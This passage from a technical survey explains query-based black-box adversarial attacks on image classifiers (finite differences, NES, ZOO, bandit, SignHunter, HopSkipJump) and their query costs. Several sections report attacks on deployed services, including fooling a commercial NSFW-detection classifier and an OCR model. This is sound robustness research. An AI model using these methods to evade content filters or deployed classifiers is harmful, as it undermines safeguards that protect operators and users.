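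ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) Σ (L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)) u_i.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change of viewpoint. The estimator is unbiased for the gradient of L_σ, but not for the gradient of L. How far L_σ is from L depends on σ.

### NES, SPSA and random gradient-free minimisation

Papers on attacks use several names for this estimator, which researchers in different fields developed for different reasons.

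Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is the oldest of them. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) introduced it for functions that can only be measured with noise. Spall (1997) explains in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* that its main attraction is needing only two measurements of the loss, however many parameters there are. The entries of the direction v are usually +1 or −1. Cao (2014) notes in *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* that this choice is optimal in the long run but may not be for short runs.

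SPSA divides the difference by each v_i, whereas the Gaussian estimator multiplies it by each u_i. The two operations are identical for entries of ±1 but not for Gaussian entries, some of which are so close to zero that their reciprocals are very large. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use ±1 directions in their SPSA attack for this reason. Salimans and colleagues list SPSA as another name for the Gaussian estimator, which is only loosely accurate.

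Natural evolution strategies (NES) came from evolutionary search. The method, described in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011), keeps a probability distribution over candidate solutions and shifts it towards better ones. The full version adapts the distribution's shape as well as its centre, and follows the natural gradient, which corrects each step for the distribution's current spread. Attackers usually use N(x, σ²I) with a fixed σ and move only the centre, x. The natural gradient is then σ² times the ordinary gradient, which changes the step's length but not its direction, so this version of NES reduces to the smoothed-loss estimator.

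Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, studied the same estimator using optimisation theory, and later extended the work with Vladimir Spokoiny. He proved that for convex functions such methods usually need at most about n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. This guarantee does not cover attacks, because a network's loss is not convex in its input. The 2019 survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* reports that Nesterov and Spokoiny also proved worst-case bounds for non-convex functions, including non-smooth ones, and that the underlying idea is much older than their paper.

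| Method | Directions | How it turns a difference into a vector | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | One coordinate at a time | Fills in that coordinate's slope | Cost grows with d |
| SPSA | Usually entries of ±1 | Divides by each entry | Designed for noisy measurements |
| NES | Usually Gaussian | Multiplies by the direction | Can also adapt the noise distribution |
| Nesterov and Spokoiny | Gaussian | Multiplies by the direction | Bounds on the number of steps |

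The choice among the random-direction methods probably matters little to an attacker. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and coordinate-wise estimation, and concluded that the specific optimiser is "relatively unimportant".

### Choosing the step size

The gradient of L_σ is the average of the true gradients at the noisy points, which typically lie about σ√d from x, so a larger step σ averages over a wider region. For a loss with smoothness β, this average differs from the true gradient at x by at most βσ√d.

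This bias can help an attacker. With a budget of ε = 1.2, a sign step along the small network's true gradient fails, although the corner (2.2, 0.8) would fool the model. Repeating the ±1 calculation with steps of 0.9 gives an average estimate of (0.052, −0.193). Its first entry has the opposite sign to the true slope, and a sign step along this estimate reaches (2.2, 0.8). The model classifies all four queried points correctly, so the attacker did not find the adversarial point by chance while querying. The larger steps reached the region where the first hidden unit switches on, which the exact gradient does not reflect. Uesato and colleagues also distinguish an exact gradient, which describes an infinitesimally small region, from gradient-free methods, which measure changes over finite distances.

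A small step has the opposite problem, because it magnifies any error in the returned scores. If each loss value can be wrong by η, a central difference can be wrong by η/h. With M for the size of the third derivative, the total error is at most about

Mh²/6 + η/h,

which is smallest when h = (3η/M)^(1/3). For the slope of x₂ in the small network, M is about 0.06. If the model returns 32-bit probabilities, the best h is about 0.01. If it rounds them to two decimals, the best h is about 0.65.

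With the rounded probabilities, a step of h = 0.01 fails because every query returns 0.92 and every difference is zero. With h = 0.1, some queries return 0.92 and others 0.93, and the estimate is (−0.054, −0.054), which has the right signs but inaccurate values. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) covers noisy functions more generally. It derives the number of samples and the sampling radius needed for finite differences, linear interpolation and two kinds of smoothing.

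Rounding the input can also erase small changes. An 8-bit image has 256 levels per colour channel, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a change smaller than about 0.002 rounds back to the original value. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 would alter only about 5% of the stored values. A step that works on a model the attacker runs locally, which accepts any decimal number, may therefore have almost no effect on a service that first stores images in 8-bit form.

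### ZOO

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses central differences with h = 0.0001 to reproduce Carlini and Wagner's attack, which normally requires backpropagation. The attack minimises the squared ℓ2 size of the change to the input plus a penalty based on the margin loss. The original penalty uses logits, so *ZOO* replaces them with log probabilities.

ZOO estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen coordinates per round and updates only those, which takes fewer queries than estimating the full gradient. Each round uses 256 queries, two per coordinate. The updates use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each coordinate according to its past gradients.

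ZOO's results on small images were close to those of the white-box attack. It fooled the MNIST classifier in every untargeted attempt and 98.9% of targeted ones, with changes almost the same size as the white-box attack's. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 100% of untargeted attempts and 96.8% of targeted ones. Attacks through a surrogate model did much worse, with targeted success rates of at most 26.7% on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10.

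Inception v3 was harder to attack. Chen and colleagues restricted the change to a 32 by 32 colour image, which they enlarged to full size before adding it to the picture. This cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large.

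The only targeted test on Inception v3 tried to make the model classify one picture of a bagel as a grand piano. The untargeted attack had failed on the same picture. Chen and colleagues started with the 32 by 32 grid, moved to finer grids as progress slowed, and sampled more often from the regions that had changed most. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the gradual refinement, and took about 2,200 more rounds without the selective sampling.

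### Grouped pixels and a commercial classifier

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) combined finite differences with the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. It divided the pixels at random into groups of eight, changed all the pixels in a group together, and assigned each of them the group's average slope. This reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient by a factor of eight. The method falls between changing one coordinate at a time and changing all of them at once in a random direction.

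The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, where they range from 0 to 255.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every pixel | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| One step, groups of eight | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Many steps, every pixel | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
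| Many steps, groups of eight | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| SPSA | 96.7% | 8,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping pixels makes a single-step attack much less effective but barely weakens a multi-step attack, because each step uses a fresh gradient estimate and can correct earlier mistakes. Bhagoji and colleagues report that ZOO used about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10. They also tried grouping pixels by principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images. This worked better for single steps but requires data similar to the model's training set.

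Bhagoji and colleagues found that SPSA performed worse than grouped finite differences and was more sensitive to its step sizes. However, they used only one pair of queries per update. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA converged faster when they averaged many pairs before each update, so the comparison is better evidence about one implementation than about random directions in general.

Bhagoji and colleagues then attacked models from Clarifai, an image recognition company. One of them detects images that are not safe for work and returns a confidence score for each category. The grouped attack fooled it on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), using about 200 queries and a minute per image. In another test, the label for a picture of a drug and a syringe changed from "drug" with confidence 1.0 to "safe" with confidence 0.67 after 197 queries. The success rate is only a rough guide because the sample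 is small and the researchers chose the images themselves. But the test shows that the method works on a deployed model whose training data the attacker has never seen.

In the same paper, attacks based on the margin loss used a step of 0.01, while those based on cross-entropy needed a step of 1.0 because the probabilities responded less to small changes. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the models' probabilities to two decimals, no attack succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. They kept the attack settings unchanged, however, and an attacker who noticed the rounding could take larger steps.

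### The NES attack

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) applied the paired Gaussian estimator to Inception v3. They estimated each gradient by querying 50 noisy copies of the image, in opposite pairs with σ = 0.001, and then took the same projected sign step as in PGD. They tested the attack on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

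The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That many queries allows about 230 gradient steps, and is roughly 2% of the number needed to compute one full central-difference gradient. Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500, so an attack of this length would have cost about $22, and one with a million queries about $2,400.

Ilyas and colleagues say their NES attack needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. ZOO's bagel attack took about 340 times as many queries as the median NES attack, which fits that range, but the bagel was deliberately chosen as a hard case. ZOO also looks for the smallest ℓ2 change, while the NES attack only has to stay within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, so Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

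Ilyas and colleagues also adapted the attack to services that return a score for only the most likely class. An ordinary attack has no visible target-class score to raise at the start, so the adapted version starts from a picture of the target class. It alternates between pulling the picture closer to the original image, for as long as the target remains the most likely class, and using NES steps to raise the target's score again. This succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries. They used it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, which labelled a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%.

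### The same estimator in 2026

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) uses the paired Gaussian estimator against DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages. The attacker sees only the text, with no probabilities, and so has to construct a score. The score measures how similar the text from the altered page is to the text from the clean page. It is twice the length of the matching passages divided by the combined length of both texts, so it is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 as they diverge.

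Each step queries the model twice for each of four random directions and once more to check the result. With twenty steps and an initial query on the clean page, the attack uses at most 181 queries per page. The size of the image does not change the number of queries per step, but it does affect how accurate an estimate from four directions is.

In the pilot, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, none of the nine English pages reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less. Attempts to insert chosen text into Chinese pages left the output unchanged. The attacks are difficult partly because the score changes only when the model's text changes, and the test pipeline rounds every image to 8 bits and compresses it as a JPEG before the model reads it. Sun and colleagues planned to choose σ from values as large as 4/255 so that the noise would remain after rounding and compression.

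The output changed more on one demonstration page outside the pilot, where the model fell into a loop, its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity dropped to 0.057. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their planned comparisons with random noise and ordinary JPEG damage, so it is unclear whether the estimated gradient caused the failure.

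## How accurate must the estimate be, and how many queries does it cost?

A small ℓ2 step along an estimated gradient achieves a fraction of the largest possible gain in the attack's objective. That fraction equals the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, so a query's usefulness depends on how much it raises this similarity.

### What q random directions reveal

Choose q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each of length one and at right angles to all the others. A finite difference along u_i measures the slope g·u_i. The attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results:

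ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_q)u_q

This is the projection of g onto the space that the q directions span. Its cosine with g follows in three steps:

1. The inner product ĝ·g equals the sum of the squared slopes, and so does ‖ĝ‖². The squared cosine is therefore that sum divided by ‖g‖².
2. Add more directions at right angles until there are d of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, all d squared slopes add up to ‖g‖².
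3. Because the directions are random, every squared slope has the same average, ‖g‖²/d. The first q of them add up to q‖g‖²/d on average.

The expected squared cosine is therefore q/d, and a typical cosine is about √(q/d). In the small network, where d = 2, the direction (1, 1) has a squared cosine of 0.9 with the true gradient and (1, −1) has one of 0.1, which average to 1/2. For Inception v3, with its 268,203 inputs, the formula gives:

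| Directions measured | Typical cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 67,051 | 0.50 |
| 268,203 | 1 |

As with single coordinates, each direction takes one or two queries. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions.

### Why poor estimates work over many steps

An estimate from 100 directions is almost 89 degrees away from the true gradient g, yet attacks with even worse estimates succeed. Each estimate consists of a small part along g and a much larger random error. Over many steps, the parts along g add up, while the errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps and each step used 100 new directions, the total movement would have a cosine of about 0.19 with the gradient, the same as a single step based on 10,000 directions.

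The smoothness condition leads to a similar result without assuming a constant gradient. A step of length η along a unit vector v raises the loss by at least η(g·v) − βη²/2. The best choice of η is (g·v)/β, which guarantees a gain of

‖g‖² cos²(v, g) / (2β).

On average this equals ‖g‖² q/(2βd), so the guaranteed gain per step is proportional to q, the number of directions measured. Halving q halves the gain per step but allows twice as many steps for the same number of queries. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves a matching result for smooth convex functions, with a bound on the total number of queries that does not depend on q. The attacker can therefore take many rough steps, which also makes it possible to adjust the search as the gradient changes.

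The NES attack on Inception v3 uses 25 pairs of queries in opposite directions at each step, which gives a cosine of about 0.01 between the estimated and true gradients. The median attack measured about 5,800 directions, enough for a combined cosine of about 0.15 if the gradient had stayed constant. At that cosine, an attack needs an ℓ2 change about seven times as long as one along the exact gradient. It can succeed only because the perturbation budget is usually much larger than the smallest change that would fool the model.

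### One step with mostly random signs

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate the gradient estimate must be for a single-step attack. They computed the true gradient of Inception v3 for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen share of the coordinates, and set the remaining signs at random. They then took one sign step with ε = 0.05. When they kept the correct sign for only 20% of the coordinates, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

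Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs are correct. What matters, however, is how much of the linear gain remains. A sign step with every sign correct gains ε‖g‖₁. The 20% of coordinates with known signs contribute a fifth of this on average, and the random ones contribute nothing on average, because their gains and losses cancel. The expected gain is

0.2 × 0.05 × ‖g‖₁ = 0.01‖g‖₁,

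which is the gain from a perfect sign step with ε = 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration on a large image network used an even smaller ε, 0.007. The random signs add very little noise in so many dimensions. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, the gain from the known signs is about 90 times the typical fluctuation from the others.

The 60% figure somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because it includes any images that the network would have misclassified anyway. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment and found that Inception v3 misclassified 208 of their 1,000 images before any attack. They excluded those images and also tested networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three networks, correct signs for the steepest 30% of coordinates were enough to cause about 70% misclassification. Choosing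 the steepest coordinates helps because they make up a disproportionate share of ‖g‖₁, about 58% for the top 30% if the entries are Gaussian.

An attacker with score access would normally query random directions rather than learn signs one coordinate at a time, because each random direction gives a little information about every coordinate. Finding 20% of Inception v3's signs one at a time would take about 53,600 queries. If the gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, a sign step based on random directions keeps a share of the gain equal to the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, so keeping 20% takes only about 10,700 directions.

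### Estimation as a least-squares problem

Ilyas and colleagues write the measurements as a system of linear equations. Put the k query directions in the rows of a matrix A, and the measured slopes in a vector y. The gradient must satisfy Ag = y, but with k equations and d unknowns there are infinitely many solutions when k is less than d. The minimum-norm least-squares method picks the shortest:

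ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y.

This is again the projection of g onto the space that the query directions span. The NES estimate is Aᵀy, up to a constant, so the two differ only in the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products between query directions. In high dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so with suitable scaling AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the two estimates are nearly equal.

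Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two estimates' inner products with g, but at practical sizes it is too loose to tell us much. For 100 queries and 300,000 inputs, it allows a difference of 1.25‖g‖². The least-squares inner product can never exceed ‖g‖² and the NES one can never be negative, so the difference could not be that large even without the bound. The formulas give better evidence that the two estimates agree. At these sizes AAᵀ typically differs from the identity by about 4% at most, so the two inner products also agree to within about 4%.

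The least-squares estimate is optimal in a limited sense. If the attacker knows nothing about g beyond the measured slopes, the unmeasured part of g is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Guessing it uses up some of the step's length without increasing the expected gain. Cheng and colleagues likewise find that the projection gives the highest squared cosine for a given set of measured slopes. Ilyas and colleagues cite two results from statistics:

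- If every measurement has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. This covers the case where there are enough measurements to determine g.
- With fewer measurements than unknowns, the minimum-norm solution has the lowest variance among estimators that fit every measurement.

An attacker who knows something about the gradient in advance may still be able to estimate it better. For instance, if most of the gradient's entries were zero, compressed sensing could recover it from far fewer measurements. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity of this kind in the gradients of 5,000 images, whether represented in raw pixels, wavelets or principal components. They did find two other regularities that an attacker can use.

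### Using what the attacker already knows

**Previous steps.** Along the path of an NES attack, the true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9. The attacker can therefore treat the previous estimate as one more direction to measure. Cheng and colleagues calculate the benefit for any such prior direction p. If D is its squared cosine with the gradient, then measuring the slope along p and along q random directions at right angles to it gives an expected squared cosine of

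D + (1 − D) q/(d − 1).

The prior direction captures a share D of the squared gradient, and the random directions capture their usual fraction of the rest. The total share is never below q/d, although using the prior takes one extra query per step. A prior pointing against the gradient is as useful as one pointing along it, because the measured slope gives the sign.

If successive gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the changes between them are unrelated to the estimation error, the squared cosine c² between the running estimate and the true gradient settles where c² = 0.81c² + q/d, at about 5.3q/d. Carrying the estimate forward therefore gives about the same accuracy as measuring five times as many random directions at each step.

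The measured savings were smaller. In targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images, Cheng and colleagues reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484 by reusing the previous estimate. With half the step size, reuse cut the median from 1,596 to 572. Reuse helps more with small steps because the gradient changes less between them. Their theory doesn't guarantee a benefit with the largest step that the smoothness condition recommends, because the slope in the step's direction can be zero afterwards.

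Nearby pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. When Ilyas and colleagues replaced each square tile of the gradient with its average, the result still had a relatively high cosine with the original, even for large tiles. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce Inception v3's 268,203 unknowns to about 7,450. With 100 directions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient rises from 0.019 to 0.116c, where c is the cosine between the tiled and true gradients. Tiles with sides of k pixels improve the estimate whenever c is above 1/k.

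The prior direction can also be the gradient of a surrogate model that the attacker owns. If that gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, so that D = 0.01, measuring the slope in that one direction on Inception v3 is as useful as measuring it in about 2,700 random directions. A surrogate too poor for a reliable transfer attack can therefore still save a query attack many queries. Cheng and colleagues tested only the historical prior in their own attacks because an earlier study had already found that surrogate gradients made query attacks much more efficient.

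### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues combined the first two kinds of prior knowledge in an attack based on bandit optimisation, a framework for choosing actions repeatedly when the only feedback is the loss of each action taken. The attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient and repeats two operations:

1. Move the image a small step along v.
2. Choose a random direction u, and use one query each to compare the slopes along v + δu and v − δu. Shift v towards the steeper one.

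The guess v starts at zero for each picture and carries over from one step to the next, so two queries per step are enough to refine it. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, the attack stores v on a coarse grid and enlarges it before each step.

The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ2 queries | ℓ2 failures |
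|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, previous steps only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, previous steps and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

Averaging queries over successful attacks makes a stronger attack appear to need more queries, because its average includes harder images that the weaker attack failed on. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the bandit attack without tiles appears to use slightly more queries than NES by this measure. On the images where NES also succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries without tiles and 703 with them, compared with 1,735 for NES.

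The bandit attack's advantage over NES mostly carried over to two other image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, although Ilyas and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for Inception v3. The exception was VGG16 under an ℓ2 budget, where the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%. The bandit attack has more settings to tune than NES, which may explain part of this result.

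### Estimating only the signs

A sign step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can try to find those alone. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter algorithm does this. It starts with an arbitrary list of signs s and queries the model at x + εs, a corner of the allowed region. It flips all the signs, then each half of the list in turn, then each quarter, and so on down to single coordinates, undoing any flip that lowers the loss.

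If the loss is linear, a full pass of SignHunter finds every sign and matches the fast gradient sign method. For n inputs this takes about 2n queries, more than the n + 1 needed to flip the signs one at a time, but SignHunter makes most of its progress early. For example, if all the slopes are equally steep and the starting signs are right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second, it finds every sign in three queries.

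Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared it with the other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with Inception v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ2 queries | ℓ2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,536 | 26% | 1,394 | 42% |
| Bandit with tiles | 1,010 | 7% | 1,636 | 11% |
| SignHunter | 579 | 2% | 1,986 | 23% |

SignHunter does best under the ℓ∞ budget. On MNIST under that budget, it fooled an undefended network on every image with about 12 queries on average. Under an ℓ2 budget, it fails about twice as often as the bandit attack, because it changes every coordinate by the same amount and so cannot change the steepest ones more.

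The comparisons on small images are less reliable. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks on an artificial concave loss, and the bandit attack then failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 37% for NES, probably because its settings were unsuitable. The ImageNet comparison is more reliable, because the bandit attack's ℓ∞ failure rate there was close to the 4.6% that its inventors had reported.

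SignHunter also did well against adversarially trained networks. On a public CIFAR-10 challenge, it reduced the model's accuracy to 47.16% with up to 5,000 queries per image, compared with 45.71% for a white-box PGD attack with 200 backward passes.

In theory, an attacker might find all the signs with fewer than n queries. If a service reported how many signs in a proposed list were wrong, each answer would be one of n + 1 numbers, so it would carry at most log₂(n + 1) bits. The full list contains n bits, so finding every sign would take at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, or about 14,900 for Inception v3. A real model's loss also depends on the size of each slope, so it does not directly reveal the number of wrong signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to estimate this number from the loss, but errors in the estimates made existing search methods return wrong signs even on toy problems.

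### Limits on any method that uses function values

Zeroth-order optimisation uses only function values, and theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of queries it needs. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that, for convex functions, methods that compare two values per step need about d/τ² steps to come within τ of the best value, while methods with gradients need about 1/τ². No algorithm restricted to function values can improve on the d/τ² rate by more than logarithmic factors.

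A network's loss is not convex, so results for non-convex functions are more relevant. The usual goal is to find a point where the gradient's length is at most τ. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that for smooth functions this takes on the order of d/τ² exact function values in the worst case. A known algorithm achieves this bound, which holds even for algorithms that choose their queries at random and adapt them to earlier answers. If each value comes from a randomly sampled function whose average is the objective, the number rises to the order of d/τ⁴.

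Xia and Yuan prove that the factors d and 1/τ² have to multiply, because an algorithm cannot, in general, spend d queries learning which directions are useful and then reuse them for the rest of the search. They construct functions with about 1/τ² stages, each of which depends on a new hidden direction. Earlier answers give no information about later directions, so the algorithm needs about d queries at every stage. The proof requires d to be somewhat larger than the number of stages.

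*Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (2026) proves a joint bound for non-smooth functions when all queries stay inside a ball. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) finds an extra factor of d for deterministic algorithms on strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at or above some minimum rate in every direction. In *Colombo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system built on GPT-5.6 Sol that has established optimal or near-optimal rates for more than fifty optimisation settings.

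The bandit attack fools a model with 268,203 input values in about 1,100 queries, which is consistent with these bounds because they describe the worst function in a class. The hard functions that Xia and Yuan construct lack the similarity between successive gradients that the bandit attack exploits. The bounds also concern finding a point with a small gradient, whereas an attacker wants to cross a decision boundary. A confidently classified image may have a tiny gradient before the attack begins.

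### Reusing queries and estimating curvature

An attack can make better use of each query even where the worst-case rate cannot improve. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes ZoVH, which reuses function values from recent steps to estimate both the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. The method can then take shorter steps in directions where the loss curves sharply and longer ones where it is flatter. Estimating the curvature requires no extra queries because it uses the same ones as the gradient estimate. Storing past queries takes little memory because the computer can recreate each random direction from a short seed.

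Qiu and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network and counted the steps before the first success, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plain random-direction estimate | 1,629 |
| Earlier curvature method (HiZOO) | 1,045 |
| Query reuse without curvature (ZoAR) | 538 |
| ZoVH without query reuse | 536 |
| ZoVH with query reuse | 403 |

Either technique alone gives most of the improvement, and combining them reduces the number of steps by a further quarter. These figures imply savings in queries only if every method uses the same number of queries per step.

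Query reuse works best when the input moves slowly. After large steps, old function values come from a region the search has left, and the error this causes can cancel the benefit of more samples. In the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, reuse improves the constants in the convergence bound but doesn't change its dependence on τ. The curvature estimate also covers only the directions in the stored queries. On an input the size of Inception v3's, a few hundred stored queries would leave the curvature unmeasured in more than 99% of the dimensions.

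## What can be estimated when the model returns only a label?

Finite differences require the loss at nearby inputs, which an attacker with label-only access cannot see. Comparing labels instead gives a difference of zero almost everywhere, because the label changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary. The small network from the earlier examples outputs −1 at (1, 2), and no step shorter than 1.5 along either coordinate changes that output, so every comparison using a step of 0.1 gives zero.

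Attackers have two main ways to work with only a label. They can move to a point on the decision boundary, where even tiny steps can change the label. Or they can pick a direction and measure how far the boundary lies from the original image along it. That distance varies with the direction, so they can search for the direction that minimises it.

### Estimating the boundary's normal

The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary, taken here to point into the misclassified region. To estimate it at a boundary point x, the attacker draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q of length one and queries the model at x + δu_i for some small δ. Let φ_i be +1 if the model errs there and −1 if it does not. The estimate is

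n̂ = (φ₁u₁ + … + φ_q u_q) / q.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced this estimator. It resembles the random-direction estimators used when the model returns scores, but it uses a sign in place of each measured slope.

In the small network, the boundary nearest to (1, 2) is the line x₁ = 2x₂, and its normal points along (1, −2). At the boundary point (2.8, 1.4), a small step along (1, 0) makes the model misclassify the input, and a small step along (0, 1) does not. Adding the first direction and subtracting the second gives (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the true normal. The estimate is inexact because the labels do not show that x₂ matters twice as much as x₁.

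Losing the sizes of the slopes costs surprisingly little. Suppose the boundary is flat and q is much smaller than the number of inputs d:

1. After multiplication by its sign, every direction has a positive component along the normal. The square of this component averages 1/d, and the product of two different components averages 2/(πd).
2. The squared component of the whole sum along the normal therefore averages q/d + 2q(q − 1)/(πd).
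3. Random directions are almost at right angles, so the squared length of the sum is about q.

With q random directions in d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the label-only estimate and the true gradient is about (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)/d, compared with q/d for an attacker who sees scores. For Inception v3, 100 directions give a typical cosine of 0.015 with labels and 0.019 with scores. The label-only attacker needs about 1.6 times as many directions to match the accuracy of the score-based estimate. Finding the boundary and returning to it after each step takes further queries, but Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that sampling directions accounts for most of their attack's queries.

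Real boundaries curve, which biases the estimate. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright bound this bias using the margin S, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the original class. If the gradient of S changes by at most L per unit of distance near x, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x)‖²).

The cosine approaches 1 as δ shrinks, and δ is chosen in proportion to 1/d because of the d² in the bound. The guarantee requires more smoothness in higher dimensions. For Inception v3, it ensures a cosine of at least 0.9 only if the gradient changes by no more than about a millionth of its length over the distance δ. It also applies to the average over infinitely many directions, so it doesn't give the number of queries needed for a good estimate. ReLU networks satisfy the smoothness condition only where no ReLU switches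 on or off nearby.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump uses the normal to find a misclassified image as close as possible to the original. It starts from any input the model misclassifies, or from an image of the target class in a targeted attack, and proceeds as follows:

1. Search along the straight line between the misclassified input and the original for the boundary. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
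2. Estimate the normal there from a batch of random directions.
3. Step along the estimate, into the misclassified region. If the new point is classified correctly, halve the step until it is not.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

The binary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the sampled labels may be +1. Subtracting the average label from each φ_i reduces the noise this imbalance adds.

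In the small network, an attacker who starts from (4, 1) reaches the boundary at (2.8, 1.4), which is 1.90 from the original input. A step of length 1.90 along the rough estimate (1, −1), followed by another binary search, cuts the distance to 1.58. The same procedure with the exact normal would have cut it to 1.45. The nearest boundary point, (1.6, 0.8), is 1.34 from the original input.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, if the attacker knows the exact gradient, this procedure converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. One minus the cosine of the angle between that line and the boundary's normal shrinks almost as fast as 1/√t over t iterations. The point may be only a local optimum, because a curved boundary can come closer to the image elsewhere. Their ℓ∞ version of the attack steps along the sign of the gradient estimate and clips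 each pixel separately.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mainly compare HopSkipJump with Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk. When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, the query is wasted, whereas HopSkipJump uses every sampled label in its estimate. In their experiments, HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack and other label-only attacks. *GeoDA*, which presents a later attack based on the same normal, treats HopSkipJump as the state-of-the-art baseline. HopSkipJump can also send its queries in batches, which saves time when the model runs on parallel hardware.

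Attacks that sample without estimating a normal have improved too. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary strategy that adapts the distribution of its random proposals. The attack queries only selected proposals, so it fits 80% more generations into the same query budget.

### Minimising the distance to the boundary

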